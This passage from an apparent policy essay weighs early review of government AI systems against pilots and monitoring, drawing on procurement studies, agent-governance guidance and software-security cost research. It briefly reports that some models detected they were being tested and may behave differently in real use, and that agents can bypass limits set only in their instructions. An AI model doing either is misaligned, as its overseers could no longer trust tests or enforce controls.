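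Regulators could also learn from these records even if some companies were dishonest, because once there were enough good assessments of similar systems, each extra one would add little. This is a reasonable defence of assessments, but the benefit goes mostly to people affected by later systems. It also depends on companies recording something useful when they know a court might read it.

### Five ways the form can fail

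These pressures suggest five ways in which an early review of the claims-sorting tool could go wrong.

**The proposer assesses the proposal.** The manager who wants the tool knows the most about it, so the manager's team fills in the form. At a later stage, a reviewer could run old claims through the model and compare the results with the team's answers, but at the proposal stage there is no model to run. If the team writes that the tool will treat claimants with poor English fairly, the reviewer can call this optimistic but can't show it is false.

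A low rating saves a team work, so triage gives teams a reason to describe their projects as low-risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit has raised this concern about AI in the Dutch government. A team can get a low rating without lying, because "helps caseworkers organize their day" and "decides who gets help first" may both be fair descriptions of the same tool before anyone has settled the design. Canada's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option for anything unknown makes a low rating even easier to get.

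**The reviewer depends on the sponsor.** A reviewer may report to the executive who wants the tool, or may need that executive's support for a promotion. Krieger and colleagues cite research on compliance offices that had no real authority to change what their employers did. Hiring an outside firm may not solve the problem because, as Selbst notes, an assessor who depends on the industry for business needs a reputation for being easy to work with. An early objection is especially easy to dismiss because it is only a prediction, and the executive can respond with a more optimistic one. After testing, even a junior reviewer could point to a result, such as the model misranking 30% of test claims.

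**Staff copy text from earlier forms.** This lets a team complete the form without thinking about the project, although some copying is sensible because similar tools have similar risks and good safeguards are worth repeating. Copying is easier at the proposal stage, when a sentence like "staff will monitor the system for bias" fits almost any project. Later forms require test results, which a team can't copy from another project without lying. Selbst suggests letting developers skip a full assessment if they follow a design that regulators have already accepted. That would spread good practice, but it would also give teams a reason to make a new project look like an accepted design.

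**Nobody checks the promises.** The office might approve the tool on condition that caseworkers review every low-ranked claim within five days. That protects people only if caseworkers are still doing the reviews a year later, when the manager may have left and they may be too busy. An early assessment consists largely of such promises. Canada's second round of the questionnaire helps only if someone compares the answers with the actual system.

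Early timing makes cheating easier in all five cases, but it also reduces the motive, because the manager has spent less time and money on the idea. So early assessments may not be less honest than late ones overall. Critics have a stronger argument when they say that early assessments are harder to check.

### What might change the incentives

Edelman did not claim that procedures never work. According to Krieger and colleagues, a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found that some employers promoted more women and minorities to management after signing agreements with a federal agency. The agreements set goals and timetables, and employers were accountable for meeting them. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little, and may have harmed some minority groups.

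An early reviewer could imitate the successful agreements by setting a target, such as a maximum wait for claimants with poor English. But the office cannot measure those waits until the tool is running, whereas an employer can count its managers at any time. The target would therefore matter only if someone outside the project checked it after launch.

Some evidence suggests that publicity helps. Joy Buolamwini and colleagues tested commercial facial analysis systems and published the error rates, which were highest for women with darker skin. Metcalf and colleagues report that in a follow-up, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji found the systems named in the first study significantly less biased than systems they had not tested before. A published proposal would probably embarrass a company less, because it contains mostly plans, while these were finished products with error rates that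 anyone could understand.

The case for independent reviewers is more theoretical. Watkins and colleagues call independence crucial based on a comparison of how assessments work in different fields, but they did not measure whether independent assessors prevent more harm. Sponsors should take a reviewer more seriously if the reviewer can refuse projects, but they would also have more reason to understate the risks or call the project something other than AI. The power to refuse might therefore work badly unless the reviewer can check the sponsor's answers.

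Individual staff may matter as much as formal powers. Edelman thought that compliance staff who believed in a law's aims could make even weak procedures more effective. A mandatory review gives these staff a reason to attend meetings they would otherwise miss. Two US federal departments carried out the same privacy assessment law very differently, so the legal requirement does not fully determine how assessments are done.

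### How to tell whether a review is working

Comparing the first version of a proposal with the approved one is a better way to tell whether review has become a formality than counting rejections. If a department never rejects a proposal, its reviewers may be powerless, or staff may have stopped proposing uses they know would be rejected. If reviews work, some approved versions should have narrower purposes and some should have new safeguards, and the project's records should show that a reviewer asked for these changes.

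Risk scores are another way to test this. If Canadian teams answer without regard to the extra duties at Level III, there should be roughly as many raw scores just above 50% as just below it. A cluster of scores at 48% or 49% would suggest that teams were adjusting their answers. But some teams may have made their systems safer to score below 50%, which is what the government wants, so an investigator would also have to examine the systems.

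If critics are right, there should also be unrelated projects with near-identical answers, and approved systems without the safeguards their forms describe. Supporters should be able to point to journalists, courts or auditors who used an assessment to expose a problem, and to more design changes where reviewers are independent or can reject a proposal. None of this would show that fewer people were harmed. That would require comparing what happened to people affected by similar systems with and without early review, including people who lost out because a review delayed or stopped something useful.

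## The case for relying on pilots and monitoring instead

Some people would object to early review even if every reviewer were honest and independent. One objection is that nobody knows enough about a system that doesn't exist yet, so an organization learns more by running a pilot and monitoring the results. Another is that mandatory review delays useful systems and wastes time on harmless ones. People often make both objections together, but they can lead to opposite advice. Someone worried about ignorance may want a long, cautious pilot, but someone worried about delay would dislike that as much as a long review form.

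### Collingridge's dilemma

The argument from ignorance goes back to David Collingridge. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he pointed out that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology, and that both are seldom true at once. A well-known short version, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

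Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have predicted the effects on air quality or social life. Today we know the effects, but cars are hard to change because so many other technologies have developed around them.

Collingridge thought that trying to predict better was hopeless, and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. If such a decision is mistaken, people find out quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon undo it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes several related strategies, such as keeping other options available to avoid relying on any one technology. For the benefits office, a pilot of the claims-sorting tool in one branch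 would be easy to correct if staff kept sorting claims by hand everywhere else, but it would be hard to correct a decision to launch the tool in every branch and reassign the staff.

This is a good argument for pilots, but the office has to decide at the proposal stage to keep its manual process, before it reassigns the people who run it.

### What people learn only from use

Even with an error rate measured on a finished model, the office would have only part of the information it needs. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that most testing before release happens in controlled settings. AI systems may also respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in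 real use.

Users' behaviour is even harder to predict. Caseworkers may trust the ranking so much that they stop reading low-ranked claims, or so little that they sort everything again by hand. Claimants may learn which words move a claim up the queue. Over-trust can also grow with time. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes automation bias as over-trust in a system that has performed reliably in the past. If caseworkers come to over-trust the ranking in this way, a short pilot may end before they become careless.

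The data a tool receives can also change. A recession might bring in claimants very different from the people in the training data, making the tool less accurate even though its software was the same. The risk of a model's performance degrading is one of the concerns behind *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress.

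The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example of what testing adds. An *AI agent* is a system that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal. Google and three Singaporean agencies tested agents that could operate a computer, including on the task of helping people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent put personal details into the application that it should have left out. Its logs showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use all the information it had. The testers had anticipated this risk, which is why they tested for it, but they could not have worked out from a description how often it would happen or why.

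An office that skips early review because it plans to monitor is relying on a practice that experts consider immature. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and ran three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They found agreement that monitoring is necessary, but its methods and even its basic terms are still new. Organizations struggle to detect gradual changes in performance and to hire people who can do the work, and they share little information about incidents.

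### The cost of waiting

The argument from delay is that people go without a useful system while its paperwork is under review. Vought made this argument for the US government in the April 2025 memo, where he told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and keep risk management in proportion to the risk. He said they should, where possible, streamline approvals for uses with similar settings and risks, so an office that had already reviewed one claims-sorting tool might approve a second one quickly. Their impact assessments must also consider the effects of *not* using AI.

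In GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), officials at 10 of 12 agencies said that existing federal policy, such as data privacy policy, could get in the way of using generative AI. ExecutiveGov reported in 2026 that GAO, in a report on the Small Business Administration, had also named complex approval processes as a possible difficulty.

But a count of agencies that expect obstacles tells us little about how long reviews take. It also doesn't separate AI reviews from privacy rules and security checks, which would apply to most new software anyway. Measured review times would settle much of this, but the case for faster approval rests mostly on complaints and examples. Meanwhile, the number of generative AI use cases at 11 of these agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, so existing policy can't have been blocking everything. (84 of the 282 were still at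 the earliest stage, where an agency has written down a need and some requirements, and officials may have wanted many more.)

Companies can sometimes estimate what delay costs them. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its software for handling internal IT requests with an AI agent. The switch took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, so each month of delay would have cost the company about $10,000, minus the cost of running the agent. But Dayos did a structured risk assessment before the agent went live, so this example doesn't show a company gaining by skipping review.

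The complaint about harmless systems has more support. GAO found that 61% of the 282 generative AI use cases were for internal work such as improving written communications and tracking projects. Most of these probably needed little scrutiny. However, the category also includes human resources, where a tool might affect whether someone keeps a job, so a reviewer has to read at least a short description of each use to tell whether it needs more scrutiny.

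Taking a system away can also do harm. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit noted that the country's Social Insurance Bank had stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets, which people use to pay for their own care. When an agency stops using such a system, civil servants have to do more work by hand and receive fewer warnings of possible misuse. Opponents of strict review can fairly cite this as a reminder that manual processes carry risks too. But the Bank's algorithm was already in use, and staff don't yet depend on a system that has only been proposed, so the case is also a reason to decide early.

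The argument from delay depends on how likely an early review is to prevent a harmful flaw and how quickly monitoring would otherwise catch it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the claims-sorting tool would pay 300 people a month one week sooner, and that a review would hold it up for two months. Claimants would then wait 600 extra weeks in total. Suppose also that the tool might have a hidden flaw that would delay 100 people a month by six weeks each. If nobody noticed the flaw for a year, it would add 7,200 weeks of waiting, so the review would be worth the delay if it had better than a one-in-twelve chance of finding and preventing such a flaw. If good monitoring would catch the flaw within three months, it would add only 1,800 weeks, and the review would need better than a one-in-three chance.

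Better monitoring therefore makes early review less valuable, as its critics say. But delay is an argument against early review only if the project has to wait for the reviewer, and it may not have to if the reviewer works while the purchasing office prepares its call for bids.

### Tools that nobody proposes

Reviewers can't assess an AI use that nobody submits as a proposal. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied how this happens in city governments. They interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, mostly from IT and innovation departments. They asked each person to walk through an AI purchase, and compared the answers with the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies where they could get them. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and the sample leaned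 towards large ones, so small towns may work differently.

A formal purchase in these cities usually had six steps, including inviting bids, comparing them and negotiating a contract. Cities often acquired AI tools without going through several of these steps. Employees could buy a cheap tool with a government purchasing card, because cities require a formal process only above a certain price. They could also sign up for free services such as ChatGPT, or accept software donated by companies, foundations or universities. Cities could also "piggyback" on a contract that another government had negotiated, often without adding terms of their own.

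One procurement director said that price thresholds exist to "triage risk", on the assumption that more expensive projects are riskier. This works badly for AI. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and an IT leader in another city recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that might have shared residents' information with the vendor.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal process. Their nineteen interviews can't establish what share of AI purchases bypass review, since nobody counted them, but they do show that the ways around review are ordinary and easy to use.

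Other AI arrives inside software the organization already has. Vendors added AI features under existing contracts, and some refused to let cities opt out. One city was uncomfortable with Zoom's AI notetaker and stopped paying for Zoom. Others struggled to turn off features in software they couldn't do without. According to GAO's 2026 report on acquisitions, companies also sometimes introduced AI capabilities to federal agencies that had not set any requirement for AI.

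Some cities have found partial solutions. Three of the seven set up an AI review separate from purchasing, which can also cover free tools. One city sent even donations through a central procurement review. Another added its AI review to an online system that already handled purchases, so staff were fairly confident of catching any AI that came through it. Most of the cities were less centralized.

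A general-purpose assistant poses a different problem. A reviewer may well see the purchase but learn little from it, because employees decide afterwards what to use the assistant for. At the benefits office, one might use it to summarize a meeting and another to draft the reasons for rejecting a claim. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research on government workers who use such tools in child-welfare cases. A single approval for "an AI writing assistant" would cover all these uses, even though nobody had considered most of them.

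Agents can also take on new tasks after approval. Suppose the office approves an agent that drafts replies to claimants, and six months later someone lets it update the claimants' records. The product and supplier are the same, but the agent's mistakes can now stop a payment.

IMDA's guidance, which it updated in May 2026, addresses this by focusing on what an agent is able to do. Organizations should consider which data and systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how much it decides for itself. They should limit its access from the start, and then define which later changes will trigger a new review. A small change to the agent's instructions might need only a quick check, but a new underlying model or more autonomy could need a full one. All this assumes that someone keeps track of the agents. IMDA also warns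 of "agent sprawl", in which an organization ends up with many agents and no central management. (Data protection regulators in France, Spain and the UK have published on agents too, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.)

Dayos took a similar approach to its IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent suggests a fix and an engineer decides whether to apply it. The remaining 10% includes security changes, which the agent may not handle.

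The benefits office could sort the uses of its writing assistant in the same way. It might allow meeting summaries, require a second person to check letters to claimants, and forbid using the assistant in decisions. But a written rule depends on busy staff remembering it. For agents, IMDA prefers limits built into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in its instructions.

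### Why a pilot still needs an early look

Supporters of early review reply that a pilot is already a deployment for the people in it. If a tool delays a claimant's payment by six weeks, the delay does the same harm whether or not the office calls the tool a pilot. Yet US rules exempt some pilots from the impact assessment, and Amsterdam dropped its welfare-screening model only after a trial on real applications.

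A pilot can also be too small to reveal the harm. Suppose the office tries the tool on 400 claims, 20 of them from people with poor English, and the tool misplaces 10% of other people's claims but 20% of theirs. The office should expect four errors among those 20 claims, compared with two if the tool treated everyone alike. But about one such pilot in five would, by chance, produce two errors or fewer, and the tool would look fair. A pilot with ten times as many claims would almost certainly reveal the difference, but the tool would misplace the claims of about 40 people with poor English.

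The office could avoid most of this harm by running the tool in the background while staff continued to sort claims by hand. It could then measure the tool's error rate without affecting anyone's payment. This test would not show how caseworkers respond to the rankings, because they would not see them.

Someone also has to decide in advance what to measure. If the office doesn't record which claimants have poor English, monitoring won't reveal that they wait longer. Croy makes a similar objection to Collingridge, arguing that nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution from cars because nobody knew it would matter. Making a decision easy to correct costs money, and people can't judge how much to spend without some idea of what might go wrong.

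Croy answers that prediction is a matter of degree. People in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could predict the effects of cars. Genus and Stirling add that knowledge about similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when little is known about the technology. Most AI proposals are probably closer to the case of the electric car. A benefits office is seldom the first to sort claims by software, so a reviewer can ask what happened elsewhere. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because there is much less experience to learn from.

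Contracts are another reason to examine systems early. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign a contract before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. Three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated, but only after harm had appeared during use. Vendors often gave the cities no performance evaluations after deployment. Staff responsible for a gunshot-detection system had to develop their own measures of whether it still worked. Seven of the 19 interviewees thought vendors should do this kind of monitoring, although vendors have little reason to report bad results.

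Asking vendors questions early was sometimes useful. One maker of autonomous drones was open about the technology's limits, which helped a city write rules against using it in conditions where it was inaccurate. In another city, where an AI review was mandatory, a vendor claimed that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", and the IT director refused the purchase. Reviewers elsewhere lacked that power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the cities' standards.

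Organisations can also review a project in stages. GovTech, the Singaporean agency that builds digital government services, did this with AI coding assistants, according to IMDA. It tested the assistants and added technical controls before the first release in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, only on lower-risk systems, and without connecting them to outside tools. During this phase, GovTech prepared central logging and further controls. It then began extending access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. The lessons it reports from the first phase are mostly practical, such as fixing network settings and asking users for approval less often. GovTech's experience is therefore good evidence that staged review is workable, but it provides little evidence about whether the stages prevented harm.

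### How to divide a reviewer's time

Few people in this debate want only early review or only monitoring. Rao and colleagues see monitoring as a complement to earlier testing, and IMDA recommends both assessing risks at the start and rolling agents out gradually. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where a limited number of reviewers should spend their time.

Suppose a department has one reviewer with 200 working days a year, and staff propose 100 uses of AI. Spending half a day on each proposal would take 50 days. The other 150 would be enough for either full early reviews of 15 proposals or checks on 15 systems already in use, at ten days each. The reviewer could also spend some of that time looking for tools that nobody declared, which reviewing proposals would not uncover.

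If reviewers can recognize harmful proposals on paper, early reviews are probably the better use of their time. Otherwise, they will do more good by watching systems in use, provided that managers will switch one off when the results are bad. It also makes sense to spend more time early on a system that could get someone wrongly arrested, since nobody can undo an arrest, and to leave a tool that suggests meeting times to monitoring. The claims-sorting tool is a harder case, because its mistakes could be serious for a few claimants and go unnoticed by everyone else. How much early attention it deserves depends partly on how much more it would cost the office to fix it late.

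## Whether early fixes are cheaper: the record of software security

The best figures on the cost of late fixes come from ordinary software, where researchers have collected them since the 1970s. Many software companies now try to *shift left*, which means moving testing and security work to earlier stages of a project. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a research survey, reports that this typically means automated tools scan each code change developers submit and block it if it fails. By then the team has already chosen a design, so these scans come long after the proposal stage.

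### A flaw found on paper

*Threat modelling* is more like an early review of AI. A team draws a diagram of a planned system, marks where data enters, moves and leaves, and asks at each point how someone could abuse the system. Many teams work through a list called STRIDE, which covers six kinds of threat: posing as someone else, tampering with data, denying having done something, exposing information, making a service unavailable, and gaining permissions one shouldn't have.

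Suppose the benefits office plans a website where claimants can read letters about their claims. In the diagram, the site takes a claim number from the web address and fetches the matching letter. When the team gets to "exposing information", someone notices that nothing checks whether the claim belongs to the person logged in. A claimant who changed one digit in the address could read about a stranger's illness. The team adds a sentence to the design requiring this check. If nobody had noticed until after launch, a programmer could perhaps have added the check in an hour, but strangers might already have read the letters.

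Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, measured how many flaws threat modelling can find. They gave two threat modelling tools only diagrams and written descriptions of two practice applications, which contain 70 known flaws between them. Microsoft's tool identified threats that matched 39 of the flaws (56%), but it missed all ten in an AI customer support feature. The researchers' own tool, built around a large language model, matched 65 (93%), although for one application this took extra project documents and the combined results of two runs.

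These are high scores for work done without looking at any code. But Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms. Their diagrams also described finished applications, and a proposal for an AI system is usually much vaguer.

### Where the hundredfold figure came from

Advocates of "shifting left", or moving checks earlier in development, usually argue that a late fix costs up to 100 times as much as an early one. In 1976, the American software engineer Barry Boehm first reported that the cost of a fix rose steeply the later it was made. In a 1981 book, he combined data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, and found that the cost rose about a hundredfold. It rose much less in small projects.

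Twenty years later, in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Basili were more careful, writing that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive. They explained that they added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was nearer 5 to 1. Good design could also reduce the ratio for large systems by confining most fixes to small parts of the code. Steve McConnell, in *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001), gave 50 to 200 times as the highest published ratio he had seen, citing a 1988 article that Boehm co-wrote.

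Many people cite a different source, the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Synopsys, a chip-design software company that also sold security-testing tools until 2024, cites it in *Cost to fix bugs during each SDLC phase*. Laurent Bossavit, a software developer who investigates such claims, tried to find the original study. He traced it to a textbook by Roger Pressman, who had cited course notes from 1981. Bossavit found no other trace of an institute with that name, though IBM once had a Systems *Research* Institute. Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter Computer Things, concludes that the study doesn't exist.

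In *Diseased disciplines*, Bossavit found a similar problem with another popular source, a 1999 presentation by Robert Grady. Grady's chart showed that among bugs found after release, those introduced earliest cost the most to fix. People who cited Grady printed a different chart, in which the same bug costs more to fix the later it is found. In an earlier article, apparently about the same study, Grady had admitted that he had not recorded repair times accurately and had borrowed averages from other studies.

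Early fixes may still be cheaper even if the citations for that claim are bad. One reader replied to Bossavit that the reasoning is sound without any statistics, because programmers keep building on an early decision and have more to redo if it was wrong. Another defence, in *Why I don't Myth the Old Days* (2023), is that the old figures came from a completely different era of software development. This may excuse the people who first published them, but it is a reason not to apply them today.

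### Measuring the delay in 171 projects

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Half of the projects lasted 61 days or less, and the typical team had six people. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time by the minute and record when each mistake was made and fixed.

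Menzies and colleagues defined delay as the number of project phases between the mistake and the fix. To measure effort, they took the time a team spent on a review or test, including repairs, and divided it by the number of mistakes the team dealt with. The typical (median) fix took only slightly longer in late testing:

| When the mistake was made | Fixed at the first check | Fixed in system testing |
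|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

The increase was statistically significant in only one case. Mistakes made in planning took 8 minutes to fix when a team found them in a review of the requirements and 24 minutes when it found them in the first tests of the code.

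The study is strong evidence against a hundredfold rise in fix times during development, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Fix times varied widely, especially for requirements mistakes that survived until system testing. The slowest tenth of those took more than two hours each, compared with 42 minutes at the first check. Requirements mistakes are the most similar to mistakes in an AI proposal, so a doubling or tripling of their fix times would matter.

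The study has other limits. The Team Software Process encourages teams to catch mistakes early, which may have prevented the worst cases. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed the process. About a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation. Most importantly, the data cover only the period before delivery. Menzies and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because earlier studies reported large increases even before delivery.

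Earlier tests had been inconclusive. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2020) reports a literature search that found only ten papers testing the claim; five supported it and five did not. The 2016 result changed some minds, including that of Wilson (2021), who had taught the rising cost curve for over twenty years and accepted in a review of the study that the curve was wrong.

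*Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (2020), by Derek Jones, who analyses software data, examines records of 7,503 fixes to one avionics system. Fixes took slightly longer when more phases had passed since the mistake, but the delay explained only 6% of the variation in fix times. Differences between individual programmers mattered more. Jones adds in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) that looking for mistakes early also costs money, and that people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try running software. Reviewers of AI proposals have the same difficulty, since a caseworker might ignore a twenty-page assessment but notice within a day that a tool ranks claims badly.

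### Bugs that reach users

Two studies suggest that fixes become harder after release. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared about 7,000 bugs that had reached users with an equal number that developers had caught before release, all from open-source projects. The median time to close a report was 14 days for bugs caught before release, 25 days for bugs that reached users in C or C++ programs, and 28 days for bugs that reached users in Java programs.

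These are calendar days, so they include time when nobody was working on the bug. The two groups also contained different bugs. The ones that escaped were mostly in older code, and a bug that gets past every test may be hard to fix whenever someone finds it. A study of 37 projects at a bank, *An industrial study on the differences between pre-release and post-release bugs*, also found that bugs were more complex to fix after release. About 82% of the post-release fixes involved adding code, which suggests developers had left something out.

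Neither study supports anything like a hundredfold increase in cost, though a large increase is still plausible for some mistakes. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) suggests that the increase is largest once a mistake has become part of a system's basic structure, a contract or live data, but presents this as a judgement, not a measured result. When an office buys an AI system, a mistake can easily become part of all three.

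### What happened at Microsoft

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is the best-known attempt to build security in from the start. The company developed it after a series of "security pushes" in 2002, in which whole product teams stopped to look for flaws. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes what the SDL required.

Each product team got a security adviser when it started planning. At the design stage, the team had to identify the parts of the software that security depended on and list the features an attacker could reach. It also had to make a threat model of each component and choose a defence against each threat. Features that most users didn't need were supposed to be off by default. Later stages included automated code scans, code reviews, tests with deliberately malformed input, and a final review by a separate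 security team. Engineers had to take security training every year.

Microsoft measured the results mainly by counting security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it fixes a flaw in a released product. By Microsoft's count, Windows 2000 Server had 40 bulletins rated "critical" or "important" in the first 320 days after release, and Windows Server 2003 had 9. The database SQL Server 2000 had 13 bulletins in the 15 months before an update called Service Pack 3, and 3 in the 15 months after it. eWeek gives totals of 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for its successor. Depending on the count, the drop was roughly 60% to 80%.

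These are large reductions in actual flaws in products people used. But much of the work came late. Windows Server 2003 was already in beta testing when its security push began, and some customers were running the beta, as Microsoft explained at the time. SQL Server 2000 had been on sale for years when its team began a similar push. The teams made threat models during these pushes, but the software already existed. The figures are therefore better evidence that a company can fix a product late than that it has to start early.

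The bulletin counts also don't isolate the effect of threat modelling, because Microsoft introduced training, scanning tools, code reviews and new tests at about the same time, with strong support from Bill Gates and other senior managers. Turning features off by default would have reduced the number of serious flaws even if the code had been no better. The number of bulletins also depends on how hard outsiders look for flaws, and the 13 earlier fixes to SQL Server may have left fewer easy flaws to find.

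Microsoft's security team thought threat modelling was the most valuable part of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner and Howard describe this as opinion and add that threat modelling would achieve nothing if nobody acted on the results. They also thought it was too soon to make conclusive claims about the SDL as a whole. To isolate the effect of design review, Microsoft would have needed to compare similar teams that had the same training and tools but differed in whether they made threat models.

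### Fewer flaws, or more work for developers?

Recent research has not filled this gap. The most relevant study, *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025), looked at npm, a large public collection of JavaScript packages. It matched packages that followed particular security practices with similar ones that did not. Most practices were associated with fewer known vulnerabilities, but code review was associated with more, possibly because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise stay hidden. Packages that followed any of the practices also took longer to fix vulnerabilities. The practices may not have caused any of these differences, because careful developers probably do other things differently too.

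Some larger claims have very little supporting evidence. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) cites a 30% drop in security incidents at one company and a 40% drop in vulnerabilities found after release at another. Both figures come from case studies by a company that sells security training. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026) describes an organization that moved its quality checks earlier, but deliberately makes no claim about whether defects fell.

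*Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer result from an experiment with 84 students in 14 teams. Teams offered bonus points for code in which automated scanners found fewer problems ended up with significantly fewer problems per line. But the researchers used the same scanners to measure the result, so the code may have improved mostly in ways the scanners could detect. The experiment also tested the effect of a reward rather than the effect of acting earlier.

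Scanning code during development seems to remove some bugs. At one organization in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), the number of bugs left after testing fell from 1.9 to 1.2 per thousand lines of code. But developers have to sort real problems from false alarms and wait for the scans to finish. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* lists both among the main difficulties of the approach, along with resistance from developers and a lack of training. Shift-left programmes therefore probably remove some bugs and move some work onto developers, but none of these studies measured how much work they moved.

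AI is making late repairs to code much cheaper. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), AI coding agents, with help from an automated checker, repaired code changes that broke a project's rules, at an average cost of between $0.17 and $1.73 per change. The cheapest model succeeded in 90% of its runs. This weakens the case for finding coding mistakes early, but it has less effect on the case for finding planning and design mistakes early, because coding is only part of a project. In 289 safety-critical projects that Jones examined in *Project implementation time savings using coding agents* (2026), coding took an average of 32% of the time.

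### When a review pays for itself

Whether an early review saves money depends on more than the price of a late fix. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal has a serious flaw, and *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it and the team fixes it. The review pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × (late cost − early cost) > cost of the review

If one proposal in ten has a serious flaw (*p* = 0.1) and reviewers catch 40% of these flaws (*d* = 0.4), each review has a 4% chance of catching one. Reviews then save money overall only if each flaw caught saves more than 25 times the cost of a review, or more than $50,000 for a $2,000 review.

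This test is hard to meet for everyday software mistakes. In the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied, catching a requirements mistake at the first check instead of in system testing saved about 11 minutes. With the same odds, a review looking for one such mistake would have to take less than half a minute to save time. Early review makes more financial sense when a change would mean rebuilding a product. In the earlier example of a claims-sorting tool that disadvantages people with poor English, fixing the problem would cost the office $10,000 early or $200,000 late. The $190,000 difference would justify a review costing up to $7,600.

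That calculation assumes the office would pay for the late fix. In the example it wouldn't, because it valued the harm at only $50,000. Early review would then save $40,000 (the harm minus the cost of the early fix) and would be worth at most $1,600.

A comparison of early and late fixes should also count any harm people suffer before the fix, which can be far greater than the repair bill. On the benefits website, adding the missing check might take an hour at any stage, and the main loss from a late fix is the claimants' privacy. A cost model in *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019) gives most weight to such losses. It excludes the basic cost of a repair, which somebody has to pay sooner or later, and counts the extra costs of a bug that reaches users, such as lost revenue and penalties.

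False alarms raise the saving needed to justify a review. Suppose the reviewer wrongly objects to one in five of the sound proposals, and each mistaken objection costs the office $20,000 in delay and unnecessary changes. Since nine proposals in ten are sound, false alarms add an average of $3,600 to the $2,000 cost of each review. Catching a flaw would then have to save more than $140,000, or more than $95,000 if the reviewer raised half as many false alarms. A reviewer who objects to everything could easily cost the office more than the flaws would.

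All these probabilities are invented, and there are no good figures for AI proposals. Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews of software catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%. At 60%, the saving would need to be only about 17 times the cost of a review. But those reviewers were examining existing work, so their catch rates probably overstate what a reviewer can find in a proposal.

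### Flaws without a patch

Part of this applies directly to AI. An AI system can have ordinary security flaws, and a reviewer can find some of them in a diagram. Under Microsoft's rule about turning off unnecessary features, an AI agent that doesn't need to change claimants' records wouldn't have permission to do so.

The comparison with software security fails when the purpose of an AI system is itself harmful. Everyone at the benefits office would agree that strangers shouldn't read claimants' letters, and any competent programmer would know how to stop them. But one agency's managers wanted a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any, and no programmer could fix that with a patch. The agency would have to drop the idea or choose another purpose, and managers may sincerely disagree that the idea is harmful.

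Research on the cost of fixing software mostly leaves out systems that work as intended but cause harm. Menzies and colleagues counted a problem as a defect only if a team had to change the product to make it correct. By that definition, a fraud model that did exactly what its managers had asked for would have no defects, even if it accused many innocent people. Anyone with the right access could switch the model off in minutes, so most of the cost of stopping it would come from getting out of the contract and bringing back the staff who used to do the work.

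## Whether privacy assessments change designs

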